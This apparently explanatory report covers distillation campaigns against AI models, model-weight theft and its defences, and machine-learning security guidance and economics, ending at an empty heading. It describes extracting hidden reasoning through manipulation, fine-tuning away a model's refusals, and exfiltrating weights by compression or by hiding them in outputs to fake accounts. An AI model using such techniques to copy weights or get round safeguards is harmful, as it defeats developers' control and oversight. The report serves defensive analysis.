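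Some of the requests were meant to recreate the reasoning that customers normally can't see. DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the thinking that could have led to it. This produces plausible reasoning to train on, though not necessarily the steps Claude originally followed.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It published descriptions of this evidence but not the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the accused companies and favours restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In its post, it uses the campaigns to argue for those restrictions.

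A larger accusation followed in June. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to senators, blaming operators linked to Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges through some 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic specifically linked the operators to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory.

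Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi's, according to ThePrint. The report's period includes the Alibaba campaign, so adding the June figure to the September totals would count those exchanges twice.

In September, OpenAI described a smaller but more technically unusual case in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that users manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing hidden reasoning in a readable form. OpenAI first noticed the activity on July 1. It saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and the campaign had grown to 15,000 users by July 28, when OpenAI stopped it. The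 users did not break OpenAI's encryption or gain access to other people's stored conversations.

OpenAI said people working for Moonshot were behind a central part of the activity, but it gave no technical evidence for this and was unsure whether all the activity was connected. OpenAI fixed the flaw and warned that other companies' models had it too.

The accused companies have said little in public. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* had received no reply from Alibaba when it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and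 accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. His criticism doesn't address whether Alibaba used fake accounts, though he may be right about Anthropic's motives.

### The US government's advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the U.S. government's most detailed public account of the practice.

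The agencies can draw on intelligence that companies don't have, so their support makes the accusations more credible. But they are not neutral, since part of their job is to protect American technology from China. They may also have relied on some of the same company reports, so the advisory may not be fully independent evidence.

Some of the advisory's dates cannot be right. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before Claude 3.7 (February), GPT-5 (August) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) came out, so none of those three can have helped to train the original R1. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also released publicly only after the period in which DeepSeek allegedly copied them.

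DeepSeek later released updated versions of both its models, and the agencies may have merged several versions and campaigns into one list. The mistake makes the advisory poor evidence for how much distillation contributed to R1, the model that first made DeepSeek famous, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent.

### How much does distillation explain?

The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. Scale shows how much effort a company put into collecting data, but not how much the data improved its models.

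The amount of data was large enough to matter. Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give MiniMax and Moonshot a total of roughly 150 to 400 billion. By comparison, Ai2 fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion tokens. Lambert thought the Claude data could meaningfully improve a model, but did not consider it a crucial factor in the companies' success.

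Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect, but their small number does not prove this. At the same length, they would total between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. This comparison probably exaggerates the exchanges' value, because in some of them DeepSeek asked Claude only to grade answers or to rewrite replies on politically sensitive subjects.

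A stronger reason for doubt is that the best models now gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and its weights are adjusted to favour the attempts that succeeded. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so a competitor's answers can't replace them. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, argues that the largest improvements come from this stage. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples, though the process was less efficient.

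Distilled examples are most useful just before reinforcement learning begins. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 0.1% of attempts. In 64 attempts, it has only a 6% chance of succeeding at least once, so it usually has no successful attempt to learn from. If training on a stronger model's solutions raises its success rate to 5%, the chance rises to 96%, and reinforcement learning can then improve the model further. A company without access to Claude could pay experts to write the first solutions instead, as American companies often do, but this is slower and more expensive.

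Epoch AI's estimate falls between the two positions. It estimates that distillation might reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability several times over. If the saving were threefold, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would still perform as if it had only about a third. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy because it comes from a few benchmarks and comparisons between companies' own large and small models.

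The dispute is sharpest over Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3 because Fable came out too late. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. This fits the claim that someone collected such data, but it doesn't show that the data improved K3.

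Lambert and Millidge both work for organisations that distil other developers' models, so they have interests of their own. But their technical argument doesn't depend on secret evidence, so other researchers can check it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, takes the threat more seriously. It warns that Chinese companies make lasting gains from each American model they distil, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research.

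The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. Only the accused companies could do this with the actual data, but outsiders could run a similar experiment with open models. Sokhansanj proposes that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation investigate how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities.

### Limits on accounts

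A provider can cap the number of queries per account and check who its customers are. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational, start-up and security-research accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most often.

These measures do little against a customer with thousands of identities. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba lasted 45 days, so the average account made

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 26 exchanges a day

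Many ordinary users make more than that. In the OpenAI case, each user sent an average of only four suspicious prompts over two days. A cap low enough to stop either campaign would also have blocked much normal use.

The hospital is in a better position because it sells to a few dozen clinics and can verify each one. If a clinic that normally requests 40 letters a day asked for 2,000, the hospital would notice. But a dishonest clinic that kept to 40 a day could still collect 10,000 letters in 250 days.

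### Detection across accounts

Since each account can look normal, providers also search for patterns that connect accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised activity or thousands of variations on one prompt. The agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommend that model developers, cloud companies and resellers share information with each other.

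A legitimate business can produce similar patterns. The hospital's own software, for instance, sends the same instructions with every patient note. Resellers also hide suspicious requests among genuine ones, and when a company spreads its requests over several providers, each provider sees only some of them. Sharing information helps, but it can expose customers' private data, and providers may worry that cooperating with competitors would break antitrust law. Sokhansanj suggests that the government issue guidance on what they may share.

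### Hidden reasoning and altered answers

Hiding a model's reasoning withholds the most useful material for training a copy while still giving users the answer. It also makes the answer harder for honest customers to check. A doctor who sees why a model recommended a drug can spot a mistaken assumption more easily. OpenAI's case shows that a flaw can expose the hidden text. Even without such a flaw, competitors can still learn from final answers or ask the model for new explanations.

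The agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Anthropic is developing safeguards with a similar aim and says they should not make the service worse for legitimate customers.

Altering answers can harm customers whom the provider wrongly suspects. Suppose 1% of 100,000 customers were distillers, and a detector caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 distillers and 990 innocent customers, who would receive worse answers without knowing it. This would be unacceptable for a service that writes discharge letters, and the hospital should block a suspicious account instead. Distillers can also test for tampering, and the agencies report that some already have systems for checking the quality of the answers they collect.

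### Watermarks that pass to the copy

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In one common design, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary in half before each token. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of the halves. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count how many tokens came from the favoured half.

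A model trained on watermarked answers can pick up the same preference. Suppose the hospital suspects a rival's model and has it write 10,000 tokens. Without a watermark, about 5,000 should be favoured. If 5,250 are, the standard score is

(5,250 − 5,000) ÷ √(10,000 ÷ 4) = 5

If the tokens were independent, a score this high would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million tests. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues showed that testers can detect such traces with high confidence even when only 5% of a model's fine-tuning text is watermarked, as long as they have access to the model's weights.

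A watermark identifies a copy only after someone has made it, and the copier can remove it. In 2025 Leyi Pan and colleagues eliminated inherited watermarks by paraphrasing the training text or by correcting the finished model's word choices, and the second method preserved what the model had learned. A model may also test positive without deliberate copying, because people publish AI-written text on the web, where other developers collect it.

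### Contracts, law and restricted access

A company can avoid distillation by not selling access to its best models, or by offering them only to selected customers. Both options reduce revenue, and Lambert doubts that any leading company will withdraw its API for long.

Contracts give a provider grounds to close an account and perhaps to sue, but a court order helps little if the provider can't identify the customer or enforce the order abroad. Sokhansanj argues that other areas of US law apply poorly to distillation. Copyright protects a model's code, which distillation doesn't copy, and an AI system can't be the author of its answers. Trade-secret law protects information a company takes reasonable steps to hide, but anyone with an account can see ordinary answers.

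Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that a trade-secret claim would be stronger if distillers obtained a model's complete hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence they had. OpenAI disclosed two months later that some users had obtained at least part of it.

The way a distiller gains access can also be illegal. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms of use generally does not violate the Act by itself, but using false accounts or someone else's credentials to get back in after a ban might. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

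A bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would allow sanctions against foreign companies. Lambert expects Chinese companies to keep using distillation anyway, but thinks American researchers and start-ups would be more likely to stop, even where it is legal, because they are easier to punish.

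## How are model weights stolen, and how are they protected?

In the two best-known leaks of language-model weights, the files came from people who already had permission to use them. Developers can make theft much harder by restricting who can reach the weights and how much data can leave the data centre. But *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concluded that nobody could yet reliably stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Outside assessments since then have put the leading AI companies well below that level of security.

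### What a thief gains

Someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself, not the imitation a competitor would get by distilling it. To use it, they need only its design and enough computers to run it, and RAND notes that they might be able to infer the design from the structure of the weights. RAND cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, but that generating a thousand tokens costs less than half a cent.

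A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Filters and account bans work only on the developer's service, and further training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights in this way for less than $200. It then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in their tests.

A developer can't take back stolen weights. In spring 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and ran Anthropic models without permission. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Anthropic could not have contained it if the contractors had copied the weights.

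Developers who publish their models' weights do not need to protect them from theft. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the weights of most leading Chinese models are published. If the hospital fine-tunes one of these models, it does not need to keep the base model secret, but it does need to protect its fine-tuned weights, which may contain memorised patient data.

### Routes to the weights

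RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a software flaw that nobody has fixed |
| Stealing credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | Using a hidden weakness in an encryption product |
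| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | Model extraction or tampered machine-learning software |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Working out secrets from a computer's electromagnetic signals |
| Physical access | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply-chain attacks | Compromising a supplier of software or equipment |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or threatening an employee |

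Attackers have already used most of these routes against other kinds of system. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Strong protection against one group of routes does little against the others. Good encryption doesn't help if an engineer has left an unencrypted copy of the weights on another server.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

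RAND divides attackers into five classes by their skill and resources. It defines a security level for each class, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, external security reviews |
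| 3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Weights protected during use, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The levels are based on expert judgement, and RAND did not test whether a company that adopted the measures would stop the attackers each level is meant to stop. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5.

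### What level have companies reached?

AI companies generally don't say which of RAND's levels they meet. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it hopes its models will remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it cannot promise a specific level of protection against future attackers. When Anthropic adopted this standard in 2025, it excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, which puts the standard closer to level 3 than to level 4. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended protections from about level 2 to level 4, depending on what a model could do, but these recommendations don't show what the company has achieved.

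*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment, puts the leading companies broadly at level 3. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Outsiders have limited information because companies keep many details of their defences secret to avoid helping attackers.

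### Leaks by people with access

Model weights can leak without anyone breaking into the developer's systems. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. After a Mistral model appeared online in January 2024, the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

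More serious thefts may have gone unreported. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### Theft of designs and documents

Two prominent criminal cases involve secrets other than model weights. In one, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The documents described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Meanwhile, Ding was secretly negotiating to join one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. Prosecutors said he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

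A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August a judge threw out part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge upheld the trade-secret conviction but found that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding kept copying documents for about a year, which reflects poorly on Google's defences. In October the US government sanctioned his company and four related investment entities. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

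Also in October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that staff had found the device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Kanchwala's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (2026) reports that executives regularly used the room to discuss unpublished research and product plans. OpenAI fired the engineer but said it saw no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November 2026.

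Stolen designs can help a competitor build better models for years, but the competitor must still pay for data, computers and training. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they lose value as newer models appear. Designs are also harder to protect than weights, because many employees need them and an engineer can remember the main ideas. Ding's 2,000 pages would be roughly 6 megabytes as plain text, far too little for a limit on outgoing data to stop.

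### Fewer people and shared control

Every person who can copy the weights adds to the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year. With 100 such people, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

With 20 people, it falls to 2%. Some experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless a company reduced the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted software can ease the conflict between security and research by letting researchers run and study a model without being able to copy its weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

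Companies can also require two people to approve sensitive actions. At the hospital, if one administrator asked to export the model, another would have to agree. A dishonest employee would then need an accomplice, and an intruder would need to control two accounts. The rule offers little protection if the second person approves every request out of habit.

### Protecting weights while a model runs

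Companies can encrypt weights in storage and when sending them between computers, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to run the model. An administrator or intruder who controls the machine can then copy the decrypted weights.

Confidential computing closes this gap by decrypting the weights only inside an isolated area of memory. A separate server releases the decryption key only after the processor proves, with a digital signature, that it is running approved software. If an intruder changed the software to save the weights to a file, the proof would fail and the server would withhold the key. Confidential computing can also protect training data.

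RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as an important next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for regular use with large models. It is also not completely secure. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so companies still have to guard their data centres.

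### Limits on outgoing data

The weights of a large model take up a lot of space, so a company can slow down a theft by limiting how fast data leaves its network:

time = size of the file in bits ÷ speed in bits per second

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about nine days at 10 megabits per second.

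Compression weakens this protection. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that a thief can compress a model so heavily that it works badly, then repair it with further training after the theft. They estimate that thieves could make models 16 to 100 times smaller. They measure this from two bytes per weight, so the saving is half as large for a model already stored at one byte:

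| Version of the model | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight | 1,000 gigabytes | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 16-fold compression | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100-fold compression | 20 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 4.4 hours |

A faster theft gives the company less time to notice. If the company had a 10% chance of detecting the transfer each day, a thief would succeed about 38% of the time with the original file and 89% of the time with a file compressed 16-fold.

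The evidence for 16-fold compression comes from a model with only 1.5 billion weights, which scored 56.5% on a general knowledge test originally and 54.9% after compression and repair. A version with 7 billion weights fell much further, from 70.5% to 48.5%, after slightly milder compression, though Brown and colleagues used far less data to repair it. The 100-fold figure is more speculative because it relies partly on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, and Brown and colleagues did not test how well that model worked.

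A company can also block outgoing data that doesn't look like a normal answer. A thief would then have to hide pieces of the weights in answers sent to fake accounts. Brown and colleagues modelled this for a model with 1.8 trillion weights, assuming up to 200,000 fake accounts and hidden data in a tenth of the output. If each account received ten pages of text and one image a day, the theft would take about 118 days, or less than four days with 32-fold compression. If the accounts received only text, it would take about 16 years, or six months with the same compression. Separating the servers that hold a language model from those that produce images could therefore slow a thief considerably.

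Limiting the total amount of data that leaves a data centre gives a firmer guarantee than limiting how fast it leaves. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave, an attacker cannot have stolen more than that, however they broke in. But a service that gives 100 million users ten pages a day needs to send about 3 terabytes daily in answers alone, three times the size of the trillion-weight model.

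Limiting each server separately would solve much of this problem. If 1,000 servers shared the work equally, each would need to send only 3 gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled one of them would need about 11 months to send the whole model, or six weeks to send the 125-gigabyte version. *Haiku to Opus* adds that text usually compresses better than weights do, so a company could compress its answers and set the limits even lower.

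Developers can also check that the answers came from the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such checks with a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights.

Some of RAND's experts considered strict limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate use. The limits protect small models less, because smaller files take less time to send. If the hospital's model has 7 billion weights at two bytes each, the file is 14 gigabytes and takes about three hours to send at 10 megabits per second. Network limits also don't stop an employee from carrying out a copy on a portable drive.

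A hidden mark in the weights can help investigators trace a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues added marks that recorded when and where each copy was made. The marks survived later fine-tuning, but the team did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove them.

### Can a company hold off a determined state?

Opinions among RAND's experts ranged from the view that level 3 would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. The pessimists can point to successful attacks on US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, which both had strong reasons to invest in security. States also collect software flaws that nobody else knows about and can reuse them at little extra expense. RAND concluded that ordinary commercial products could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined state, and a commercial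 model must be connected for customers to use it.

There is still a case for trying to protect weights, because a thief must complete every step of an attack and then move a very large file, which gives the defender several chances to stop them. RAND thought level 5 might take years and require help from government, but it deliberately avoided measures that depended on new scientific research. A defence that delays a theft by two years may also achieve much of its purpose, because the model will probably be obsolete by then.

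According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is developing prototypes and a standard for level 5 that AI companies could adopt. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the matching physical security, so the prototypes are not evidence that it could resist an attack by a state.

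### What strong security costs

On an isolated network, researchers can't freely install software, move data or fix a fault from home. Less drastic measures still take people away from other work. During a security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on security and safeguards. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

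CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve safety and security, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended. Protecting weights was only one reason for the delay, so the six weeks can't be attributed entirely to preventing theft.

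Competition makes companies reluctant to accept such costs. A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival with weaker security, and thieves could steal the rival's model instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation to control the pace of development at the frontier. If such legislation applied to every leading American developer, each could spend more time on security without falling behind the others, although developers in other countries could still catch up.

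## Which defences are recommended, and how much is worth spending on them?

Government agencies and security groups largely agree that protecting a machine-learning pipeline means securing the accounts and software around it, keeping track of the data, and limiting what the model can do. They also acknowledge that several attacks have no reliable defence. According to a well-known economic model, a company should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss from a breach on extra security, but this limit doesn't always hold, and it excludes harm to anyone except the company.

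### What the guidance recommends

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, also covers defences. The NSA and its partner agencies mainly advise on protecting data. OWASP, a non-profit group of software-security specialists, lists the ten main risks in applications built on language models. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them. All of this advice is voluntary.

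Ordinary security is a sensible place to start. The Cyentia Institute found that misuse of valid accounts has been the most common way into organisations for the past decade, accounting for 43% to 60% of incidents in which the method was known. Multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password, can stop many of these attacks. In 2023 Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft, which sells multifactor authentication, estimated that it reduced the risk of an account takeover by more than 99%.

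To protect training data, the NSA recommends recording every change in a signed ledger whose entries can't be deleted. Whoever changes a file signs the new version. A permanent record can conflict with a duty to delete patient data, so the hospital might keep only hashes in the ledger and store the notes elsewhere. The NSA also advises giving a model's outputs the same protection as its inputs, so the discharge letters would have the same access rules as the notes.

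The NSA advises customers to consider asking suppliers of datasets and base models for a formal certificate that their products contain no data known to be compromised. The certificate gives suppliers a reason to check their data, but it can't cover poisoned data that nobody has found. Customers should also test the exact version of a model they will run. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack in which a model seems harmless until someone rounds its weights to make it smaller.

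Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that some prompt injection attacks will succeed. The hospital could have one model read each referral letter and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the drug and the dose. A second model, with access to patient records, would receive only the form. Instructions hidden in the letter would then have little chance of reaching the model that can look up other patients. OWASP similarly advises giving a model only the permissions it needs and having a person approve risky actions.

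To limit leaks of training data, Vassilev and colleagues recommend combining differential privacy with auditing, in which developers attack their own model to measure how much it reveals. The hospital could add invented notes with distinctive wording to its training data, then test whether the model reproduces them. Auditing matters because organisations often accept a weak privacy guarantee to preserve accuracy. The 2020 US census, for example, used an ε of 19.61, which provides very little protection by itself.

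ATLAS lists less detailed answers and limits on queries as defences against model copying. OWASP also advises developers to reveal no more than necessary about the probabilities behind an answer.

The evidence for these measures varies widely:

| Risk | Recommended measure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords | Multifactor authentication, narrow permissions | Strong, from large-scale use |
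| Altered files | Hashes and signatures | Strong for changes made after signing, none for earlier ones |
| Poisoned training data | Provenance records, filtering | Moderate against crude poison, weak against attackers who plan for the defence |
| Backdoored base model | Scanning, supplier certificates | Weak, especially for unfamiliar triggers |
| Leaked training data | Removing duplicates, differential privacy | Strong, but differential privacy reduces accuracy |
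| Prompt injection | Separate models, limited permissions | Moderate for limiting damage, weak for stopping every attack |
| Copying through queries | Query limits, less detailed answers | Weak against customers with many accounts |
| Stolen weights | Few people with access, limits on outgoing data | Mostly expert judgement |

### Attacks with no reliable defence

Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning aimed at particular inputs as "notoriously challenging to defend against". They say that designing models that can withstand poisoning by a supplier is a critical open problem. They warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. Differential privacy doesn't help against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. OWASP doubts that there is a foolproof way to prevent prompt injection.

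Some of these limits may be permanent. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. Training that only makes the behaviour rarer would leave the model open to attack. But the prompt may be very hard to find, so testing a model and fixing its weaknesses can still make an attack too difficult for most people.

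Published results may also make new defences look better than they are. Studies use different tests, so their results are hard to compare, and researchers may not try hard enough to break their own methods. Vassilev and colleagues note that new defences often appear very powerful but soon fail against attacks their designers did not foresee.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those that triage emergency patients, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't prescribe particular controls, so developers have to judge which are appropriate.

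The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on July 27. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 15.

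Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty under Article 55 to protect their models and the physical infrastructure that holds them.

### Adoption and planned spending

Surveys provide little evidence of how many organisations follow the guidance. In IBM's 2026 survey, only 37% of breached organisations encrypted sensitive data both in storage and in transit, which the NSA treats as standard practice. More than half used AI agents to detect and contain threats, but only 18% used them to manage known weaknesses in their software. Organisations that avoided a breach may do better, but the survey didn't include them.

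Some of the official advice is also unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to five uses of AI, including language-model assistants and agents. NIST has so far released a concept paper and an outline for one of the five. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) drafted a companion guide, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists that draft as still under review. Both projects now have "super intelligence" in their names because the president ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use that term for AI.

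Many organisations say they will increase their spending on security. In May 2026 the Ponemon Institute contacted the 602 organisations in IBM's survey again, and 456 replied. IBM reports that 85% planned to increase it after learning what the newest AI models could do in cyberattacks. In the original survey, only 64% planned to spend more after their own breach.

The comparison may be misleading, because only 356 of the 456 organisations had heard about these models. If the 85% refers to those 356, about 303 planned to spend more. That is 66% of all the organisations that replied, almost the same as the original 64%. Some organisations may also not carry out their plans.

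### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. They started from

expected loss = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × cost if it succeeds

Spending on security makes an attack less likely to succeed, but each extra dollar usually helps less than the one before. The company should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by only one dollar.

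Suppose the expected loss is E, and spending z dollars reduces it to E × e^(−kz), where k measures how well the spending works. The company's net benefit is

E × (1 − e^(−kz)) − z

The benefit is highest when the last dollar saves exactly one dollar, which means that

k × E × e^(−kz) = 1

Solving this for z and dividing by E gives the best spending as a share of the expected loss:

z ÷ E = ln(kE) ÷ (kE)

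This share peaks at 1 ÷ e, or about 37%, when kE equals e (about 2.72). The share is lower when security works less well, because more of the spending is wasted, and when it works better, because the company needs less of it.

Gordon and Loeb studied two families of formulas, including this one. In both, the best amount to spend was never more than 37% of the expected loss, and it was often much less. For one version of the other family, the limit was 25%.

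The most vulnerable information is not always the most worth protecting. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, spending made sense only if an attack had roughly a 10% to 70% chance of succeeding. Information below that range was already safe enough, and protecting information above it cost more than it saved. For instance, if the hospital had already shared a file with dozens of contractors, it might gain little by guarding its own copy more closely.

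### When the 37% limit fails

The model assumes that:

- The company is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers a certain loss of $10,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million equally bad.
- It makes a single decision about a single threat.
- Its spending doesn't affect how often attackers try.
- It knows what a breach would cost, and that cost would not be catastrophic.
- It can buy security in any amount, with no fixed costs.

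Gordon and Loeb did not know whether the 37% limit applied to every case of diminishing returns. It does not, although *Investing in Cybersecurity* credits the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending it to many more formulas. Suppose a company has an expected loss of $100,000, and each $9,000 it spends removes $10,000 of that loss until almost nothing is left. Each step saves more than it costs, so the company should spend about $90,000, or 90% of the expected loss. Returns are constant here, but the answer would barely change if they diminished very slightly.

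The limit does hold if each extra dollar removes a constant or shrinking percentage of the remaining risk. In the counterexample, the percentage grows. The first $9,000 removes 10% of the risk, and the ninth $9,000 removes half of what is left.

Fixed costs can also justify spending more than 37% of the expected loss. For example, a $60,000 system that reduces a $100,000 expected loss by $90,000 is worth buying if no cheaper version works.

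### A worked example

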